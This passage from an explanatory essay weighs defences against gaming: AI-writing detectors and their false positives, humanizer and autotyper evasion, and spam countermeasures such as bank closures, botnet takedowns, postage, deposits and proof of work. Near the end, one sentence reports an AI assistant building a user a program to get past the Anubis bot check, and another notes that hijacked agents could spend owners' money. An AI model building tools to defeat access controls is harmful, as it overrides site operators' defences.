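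The admissions office did not use detectors at the time, so its staff had to guess which essays were AI-written. In an experiment, five of them rated up to 100 essays, half of them AI-written. Given one essay of each kind, they would have picked out the AI essay about 70 percent of the time. Of the essays they suspected, GPTZero classified about a third as human. The staff also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after the researchers controlled for quality and actual authorship. An honest applicant with a bland style can therefore bear part of the penalty meant for applicants who use AI.

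### Detectors and disguises

Universities usually rely on software to look for AI writing in coursework. Turnitin, which many already used to find plagiarism, released an AI detector in 2023. Students then ran AI text through paraphrasing programs, and in July 2024 Turnitin began trying to detect their use. Plagiarism Today's *Turnitin Launches Anti-AI Humanizer Feature* (2025) reports that Turnitin added a controlled space for students to write in in May 2025, and that August a feature to catch "humanizers", programs that remove the usual marks of AI writing.

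Pasting an AI essay into a document all at once leaves a suspicious editing history, so some students now use autotypers. These programs enter the text slowly and add fake typos, deletions and revisions, according to Oman Observer's *Student cheating impossible to detect in an AI era*. Some companies sell both detectors and tools for evading them. Their apps offer to scan students' work before they hand it in and rewrite passages that might lead to an accusation of cheating. An honest student may feel obliged to use one of these apps, which adds work and can make the essay less their own.

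Early AI detectors were more likely to wrongly flag some honest students than others. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English test. On average the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3 percent of the essays, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector, as *Who Wrote This?* (2026) recounts. Several detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, but it is also common in writing by people with a smaller English vocabulary. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the essays looked more human to the detectors, and the average rate fell to 11.6 percent.

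People still cite that figure as if it described current software, including Goldbach (2026), who uses it in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* as evidence that detectors fail. In newer tests, results vary widely by detector. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words by established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to an editing company before ChatGPT existed. Pangram, a competitor of Turnitin, reports Turnitin's own figure in a blog post, *All About False Positives in AI Detectors*.

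| Human writing tested | Detector | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 495 passages by established writers (Epoch AI) | Pangram, GPTZero | 0% |
| The same passages | Originality.ai | 4% |
| Master's applicants' essays from before ChatGPT (Isley and colleagues) | Pangram | 0.3% of applicants |
| The same essays | GPTZero | 0.8% of applicants |
| Academic writing (Turnitin's figure) | Turnitin | 0.51% |
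| Manuscripts by non-native speakers (Park and colleagues) | 13 publicly available detectors | 0% to 100% |

Isley and colleagues found no sign that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants more often, so the best commercial tools may have largely fixed the bias reported in 2023. But a school that picks a free tool could still get unreliable results. Of the 13 detectors that Park and colleagues tested, four flagged nearly every manuscript and another two flagged around nine in ten. After a professional editor polished the English, some detectors became more likely to flag the same paper and others less likely, which suggests that they respond to style as well as to who wrote the text.

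Only Turnitin's figure applies directly to student coursework, and the company reported it about its own product. Epoch AI's zero error rates come from tests on accomplished writers, and even for such writers the true error rate could be as high as about 0.6 percent after 495 correct results in a row. Detectors are also less accurate on passages under 50 words, according to Chicago Booth. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes anecdotal evidence that both people and software may mistake autistic people's writing for AI.

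AI-text detectors miss more when people try to evade them. The three detectors Epoch AI tested caught almost all text from a simple prompt. But when a model was first given five samples of an author's work and imitated the style, they missed 10 to 18 percent of passages overall and 24 to 29 percent of scientific ones. The Decoder reports that humanizers, which reword AI text to avoid detection, also worked against two of the three detectors in an earlier University of Chicago study.

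### Ten accusations in a thousand

If 1,000 students hand in honest essays and a detector has a false positive rate of 1 percent, it will wrongly flag about ten of them. If the teacher also receives 200 AI-written essays, the share of flagged students who are innocent depends on how many of the AI-written essays the detector catches.

| Share of AI essays caught | Guilty students accused | Innocent students accused | Innocent share of all accused |
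|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 180 | 10 | 5% |
| 50% | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| 10% | 20 | 10 | 33% |

Better tools for disguising AI writing harm honest students even if the detector's false positive rate never changes. Cheats who can afford a good humanizer are no longer flagged, so honest students make up a larger share of those who are. A disciplinary panel used to flags being right 95 percent of the time could go on trusting them long after a third were wrong.

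The risk also builds up over a degree. A student who submits 40 essays to a detector with a 1 percent error rate has about a one in three chance of at least one false accusation, if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a detector that wrongly flags a student's style once is likely to do so again. In that case, fewer students are falsely accused, but they are accused repeatedly, and the panel sees a second flag as confirmation when it may only be the same mistake.

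Some students accused of using AI have cleared their names. A senior at the University of Houston-Downtown who got an F for alleged AI use won an appeal, according to Wallace (2026), in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused*. DoNews' *美学生因AI检测误判胜诉，高校反思工具可靠性* (2026), an AI-written Chinese news digest, reports that Orion Newby, an Adelphi University student, won a court case in New York in January 2026. Adelphi had decided that his essay was entirely AI-generated, but the court found that the university had relied too heavily on Turnitin and had not given him a proper appeal.

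Fighting an accusation of unauthorized AI use can make the accusation public. Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026) describes a student who sued the University of Michigan and could not use a pseudonym, so anyone who searches for the student's name may find the accusation. Johnston's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) reports that professional writers face similar trouble when editors use detectors. As with the websites that Google demoted, these cases show that serious mistakes happen, but not how often.

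### Changing the task

Much of this resembles what happened to email and search. Sending became easier, so volume rose, and readers turned to automatic filters, which sometimes reject honest people. A rejected job applicant often learns no more than a firm whose invoice landed in a junk folder. An accused student at least knows about the accusation and can bring notes and drafts or answer questions about the essay. HouseFresh could not have settled its case with Google that way.

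Schools and employers can also stop relying on the signal that AI has made less informative. Google has to rank whatever pages exist, and can't supervise the owner of a headphone site while they test a pair. But a teacher can hold a supervised exam or ask a student to explain an argument aloud, and an employer can watch a candidate do a sample of the work. A better prompt isn't enough to cheat on these tests. Isley and colleagues' partner programme overhauled its admissions process after seeing their early results.

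Many institutions have not made such changes. Goldbach cites November 2026 research for England's higher education regulator that found "a significant proportion" of assessments are unsupervised. Students could use AI to complete many of them to a high standard with little engagement, sometimes in minutes. Goldbach proposes grading how students develop and defend their work. Autotypers can already fake part of the development, so grading the defence is probably more reliable.

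A supervised exam can't replace every essay, because some skills, such as building an argument from weeks of reading, can't be tested in three hours. Work samples are hard to use with many applicants. If all 69 applicants for a job did a two-hour test, they would spend 138 hours in total. An employer who tests only five would probably choose them from the same CVs and letters as before.

Employers eventually find out whether they chose well, but search engines rarely can. Galdin and Silbert suggest that employers use short trial contracts and learn about workers on the job. That suits freelancers who take on $100 coding tasks, but someone with a permanent job would have to give it up for a trial that might last a month.

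## Defences compared by who pays for them

Spammers can get around a content filter quickly and easily. *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) cites internet providers as saying that some spammers responded to a filtering change within two hours. It also quotes an estimate that misspellings and extra spaces give more than 6 × 10²⁰ ways to write "Viagra". A merchant whose replies land in junk folders is hurt much more, and may not find out for weeks. A good defence would burden optimizers heavily and everyone else lightly, and would take a long time to get around. Defenders have looked at targeting spammers' bank accounts, charging senders and reducing the rewards for gaming.

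### Closing the merchant accounts

A shop that accepts cards needs a merchant account, which a bank provides and the card network, such as Visa, can police. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced the receiving bank for 76 card purchases from sites advertised in spam (*Click Trajectories*, 2011). Three banks served the sites advertised in more than 95 percent of the spam emails they studied. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) places the banks in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St Kitts and Nevis, and warns that closing them would not end spam.

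A spammer can replace a blocked web address within minutes for a few dollars, but finding a new bank takes weeks. Banks that serve risky merchants commonly hold back 10 percent of revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines. A seller with sales of $1 million a month could therefore have $600,000 at stake.

In June 2011 Visa tightened its rules on online pharmacies and counterfeit goods. Companies whose brands the spammers were selling then made test purchases and complained to the card networks, which could fine the banks. For *Priceless* (2012), McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues followed 40 networks of pharmacies and counterfeit software shops for about two years and attempted 676 purchases. In all but a few cases, an account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. The table shows what happened when the researchers next tried to buy from the same seller.

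| After the account stopped working | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Seller used another account at the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Seller used a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints usually forced sellers to change banks, but overall they hardly raised the share that stopped taking payments. After complaints, 6 of 16 accounts for counterfeit software were not replaced, compared with 4 of 32 for pharmacies. These figures are uncertain because some sellers had learned to recognise and refuse test purchases.

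McCoy and colleagues attribute the result for software to one manufacturer that pursued every seller and every new account. In late 2011 a participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that "all OEM affiliate programs have closed", meaning the counterfeit software networks. Two networks survived by removing that manufacturer's products and continuing to sell other companies' software, since only a brand's owner could complain about it.

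Pharmacies had more ways to adapt. Some replaced Viagra with its generic equivalent, and others asked new customers for photo identification to keep investigators out. The identification checks also drove away real customers. One advertiser complained that Visa was "burning us with napalm", and another reported that only about 10 percent of his orders were going through.

A test purchase costs a few tens of dollars, far less than the seller loses. But Visa's rules classed all online pharmacies as high-risk and required banks that took on such merchants to have $100 million in equity capital, so honest pharmacies probably had fewer banks to choose from. Discover's *How to Stop Spammers* also raises civil liberties concerns, although restrictions on card payments for online gambling had already set a precedent. Closing merchant accounts does little against phishing, because a thief with a stolen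 password doesn't need one.

### How long the Rustock takedown lasted

The seizure of Rustock's control servers in March 2011 required nothing of honest senders. Spam fell from about 52 billion messages a day to 33 billion within a week, according to Symantec figures in eWeek's *Spam Volumes Dip Slightly as Bagle Botnet Fills Rustock Shoes* (2011). The total for March fell by only about 2 percent. If daily volume had stayed a third lower from 16 March, the month's total would have fallen by about a sixth, so other botnets must have replaced much of the lost spam, unless early March was unusually busy. One of them, Bagle, was sending 8.3 billion messages a day, compared with Rustock's 13.8 billion just before the takedown.

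The longer-term figures look better. CircleID's *Spam Levels Still Lower a Year After Rustock* (2012) cites the security company Commtouch, which counted about 150 billion spam messages a day before the takedown and 94 billion in early 2012. Rustock had sent about 30 billion a day, equal to a little over half of the fall. Spam had also been declining since May 2010, and other takedowns and prosecutions contributed. The two companies' counts differ almost threefold, so the trends are more reliable than the totals.

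Owners of hijacked computers also benefited. Microsoft (2011) estimated that the number of internet addresses with Rustock infections fell from 1.6 million to 0.7 million by June.

Many spammers changed their methods. CircleID describes smaller, more targeted campaigns meant to infect computers, mail that looks like a legitimate newsletter, and fake accounts on social networks. The fall in the number of messages overstates the benefit to recipients, because a convincing fake can do more harm than thousands of pill advertisements.

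### Postage and deposits

In January 2004 Bill Gates said that spam would be solved in two years. Brynjolfsson (2007) wrote that by September 2007 it made up roughly 90 percent of email. One much-discussed solution was to make senders pay for each message.

On Rao and Reiley's figures, a million spam messages cost recipients about $417 in time and earned spammers about $6. A stamp that covered the lost time would cost about 0.04 cents per message. Someone who sends 60 emails a day would pay about $9 a year, and a charity writing to 10,000 supporters would pay $4.17. Most pill spam would lose money. Phishing could survive, since a fraudster who takes $3,000 from each victim would need one victim per 6.7 million messages to cover the stamps and a botnet rented at $30 per million messages.

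If senders were charged for each email, spammers who use other people's computers might not pay at all. In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, Laurie and Clayton (2004) estimated that a million hijacked machines could send all the spam then in circulation if each sent 47,000 messages a day. At 0.04 cents per message, each machine's owner would owe about $20 a day. The bill would at least alert the owner to the infection, but they would still have to dispute it.

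AOL and Yahoo planned a voluntary form of postage, in which bulk senders would pay for direct access to inboxes. In BU Today's *How to Kill Spam Dead in Its Tracks*, Van Alstyne said he expected this to reduce fraud but increase unsolicited advertising, since legal advertisers could afford to pay.

Loder and colleagues proposed an attention bond, a deposit that strangers must put down to write to someone. The recipient sets the amount and decides whether to keep it. Known correspondents pay nothing. With a 5-cent deposit, an honest shop would lose $1 per thousand messages if 2 percent of recipients kept it, while a spammer would lose $49.50 if 99 percent did.

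A bond can also let through messages that a perfect filter would block. Suppose an advertisement is worth 10 cents to the sender and 2 cents to the recipient, but takes 3.5 cents' worth of time to read. A perfect filter for the recipient would block it. With a 5-cent bond that the recipient keeps, the sender gains 5 cents and the recipient gains 3.5. A 5-cent tax would let the same message through but leave the recipient 1.5 cents worse off, because the money would go to someone else.

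Loder and colleagues acknowledge that the bond lets recipients keep the money by pretending to dislike a message. A recruiter could lose deposits to people who accept the interview. The shop in the example also needs to have $50 available for every thousand strangers it writes to, and criminals who control someone's computer could spend the money in that person's deposit account.

IJCAI, a large AI conference, introduced a kind of postage for 2026, a $100 fee per paper, but waived it for papers whose authors had no other submission there (IJCAI's *Primary Paper Initiative*). On a mailing list for researchers, Tiwari (2026), in *AI-generated conference submissions*, suggested that the fee would also deter papers written entirely by AI. But five papers that a supervisor co-writes with five students incur $500 in fees, while twenty AI-generated papers that one person submits under twenty names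 incur none. Zachariah (2025), in *The Price of Peer Review?*, objected to the flat rate, which a rich laboratory will hardly notice but a student paying personally will.

### Paying in computing time

Proof of work requires senders to use computing time instead of paying money. In 1992 Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that, for each email, a sender's computer should solve a puzzle that takes effort to solve but almost none to check. In the best-known version, Hashcash, the computer tries numbers until a scrambling function produces a result that starts with enough zeros.

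Laurie and Clayton worked out how hard the puzzle would have to be. A spammer's own computer cost about $1 a day to run, and the spammer would want another $1 in profit. If advertisers paid 0.1 cents per message, as some once had, the spammer would need to send 2,000 messages a day. Each puzzle would therefore have to take at least

86,400 seconds in a day ÷ 2,000 messages = 43 seconds

Hijacked machines make it harder to stop spam with puzzles. Laurie and Clayton assumed that spammers controlled a million of them and set a target of one spam message per hundred legitimate ones. Meeting that target meant limiting each machine to 250 messages a day, so the puzzle for each message would have to take 346 seconds. The average legitimate user's computer sent about 60 messages a day, not counting mailing lists, and would spend nearly six hours a day on puzzles.

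Averages also hide people who send most of their mail in one sitting. Laurie and Clayton examined a day's mail from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider and found that workable hourly limits would have caught 5 to 13 percent of honest senders. They had already exempted mailing lists, which couldn't solve a puzzle for every subscriber.

Debin Liu replied in *The Economics of Proof-of-Work* (2007) that the scheme could work if newcomers and known spammers got hard puzzles and senders with a clean record got easy ones. He cited estimates by the security company CipherTrust that 30 percent of email came from addresses it had not seen before, and that more than 95 percent of this mail was malicious. Honest mail from new addresses was therefore at most 1.5 percent of all email. But CipherTrust also estimated that over 85 percent of email was spam, so roughly a tenth of honest mail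 may have come from newcomers, who would have to solve the hard puzzles.

Websites have since revived proof of work to slow down the programs that collect text for AI companies. One tool, Anubis, makes a visitor's browser solve a puzzle before the page loads. Ormandy calculated in *Anubis* (2025) that the default puzzle takes about 65,000 guesses, while a small cloud machine from Google's free tier makes about two million a second. That machine could get a week's access to 11,508 sites in six minutes. People with slow devices wait much longer for each page, and many have complained on the tool's forums.

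K. Ryabitsev-Prime, the administrator of kernel.org, which hosts the Linux source code, wrote that bots were solving a puzzle one level harder than the default, which takes 16 times as many guesses. Anubis and some other checks still filtered out about 45 percent of requests, but scrapers were using a third of the servers' capacity. In July, Zakaria (2026) reported that an AI assistant had built him a program that gets through.

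### Cutting the reward

Optimizers stop when gaming the system is no longer profitable. Closures of merchant accounts provide some evidence of this. Pharmacies typically paid spammers 40 percent of each sale. When the counterfeit software network OEMPay lost its bank, it told its advertisers to stop sending customers, so they could no longer earn money by promoting it.

Lowering rewards for everyone can have the opposite effect. If the shop in the earlier headphone example halved its commission, an honest reviewer would need 57 months instead of 40 to recover the cost of the test pairs, while a copied page would still make a profit almost immediately. The cut would drive out sites like HouseFresh before it deterred spammers.

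Platforms can do better by withholding only the money that gaming earns, as Deezer does with the fake plays it detects.

A platform that pays creators could also copy the banks and hold back their earnings for 90 days. Suppose a farmer spends $100 on clips that earn $500, and the platform detects four in five such schemes before it pays. The farmer's expected income falls to $100, leaving no profit. Honest creators would wait three months for their money, which is hard for those who live on it, and creators the platform wrongly flagged would lose it.

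### Telling people why

An explanation helps an honest person correct a mistake, but optimizers can also use it to learn what to change. This happened in card payments, where each sale carries a code for the type of business. In 2010, close to 90 percent of sales by the pharmacies that McCoy and colleagues studied had the right code. After Visa's new rules named the pharmacy codes as high-risk, sellers began to describe themselves as grocers or cosmetics shops, and by mid-2012 only about 30 percent of the sales had the right code.

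The rule still had some effect, because a false code is itself a violation and many banks close accounts as soon as they discover one. A search engine could similarly tell a site owner that the site's reviews appear to copy manufacturers' descriptions, without revealing how it detected this. An honest owner could respond with photographs and test results, which a spammer would have to forge.

Appeals also burden the platform. In the earlier example, a classifier demotes 80 unhelpful sites and 45 good ones. If all 125 owners appeal and a reviewer judges nine in ten correctly, about 40 good sites return along with 8 unhelpful ones. At half an hour each, the reviews take just over 60 hours.

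A spammer with a thousand sites could overwhelm the reviewers by appealing for every one. If each appeal required a $20 deposit, refunded only on success, the spammer would lose about $18,000 and recover about 100 sites, or $180 for each. Honest owners would usually get their money back, but one in ten would lose both the deposit and the appeal.

### When the sender is an AI agent

AI agents that shop, apply for jobs or write to strangers for their users make it easier to reword messages and create accounts. How defences have fared against optimizers so far suggests which ones would still work against these agents.

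| Defence | What it costs optimizers | What it costs others | How soon optimizers adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content filter | Rewording | Lost mail | Sometimes within two hours |
| Closing merchant accounts | Withheld revenue and lost sales | Fewer banks for honest pharmacies | Most changed banks, often within months |
| Seizing botnet servers | The whole network | Little | Other botnets partly replaced it within weeks |
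| Proof of work on websites | Almost nothing | Waiting, especially on slow devices | Many scrapers now solve the puzzles |

The slower defences took away something that optimizers couldn't quickly replace. An agent can rewrite an advertisement in seconds, but it can't make a bank open an account faster or release money the bank has held back. Payment controls should therefore also work well against agents that sell things or collect payouts. They won't stop an agent that plants opinions for someone who doesn't expect to be paid.

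Defences that depend on an account's record carry over less well to AI agents. An agent's operator can get past sender authentication by registering a new domain, as spammers do. Loder and colleagues cite earlier research showing that when identities are cheap and access is free, newcomers, including honest ones, have to "pay their dues" before others trust them. IJCAI's waiver works only as long as researchers are reluctant to submit under invented names. If each AI agent could send one free message, anyone able to create more agents could send unlimited free messages.

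A deposit lets newcomers pay upfront and get their money back later. Agents could make attention bonds more practical, since a recipient's agent could read each message and decide whether to return the deposit without taking up the user's time. But the user could tell the agent to keep every deposit, and a hijacked agent could spend its owner's money on spam. Users would need a spending limit, and honest senders would need a way to avoid recipients who never return deposits.

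Xu and colleagues' reward for checkable facts doesn't depend on identity. It gives new pages no credit, so an optimizer would gain nothing by creating a thousand accounts.
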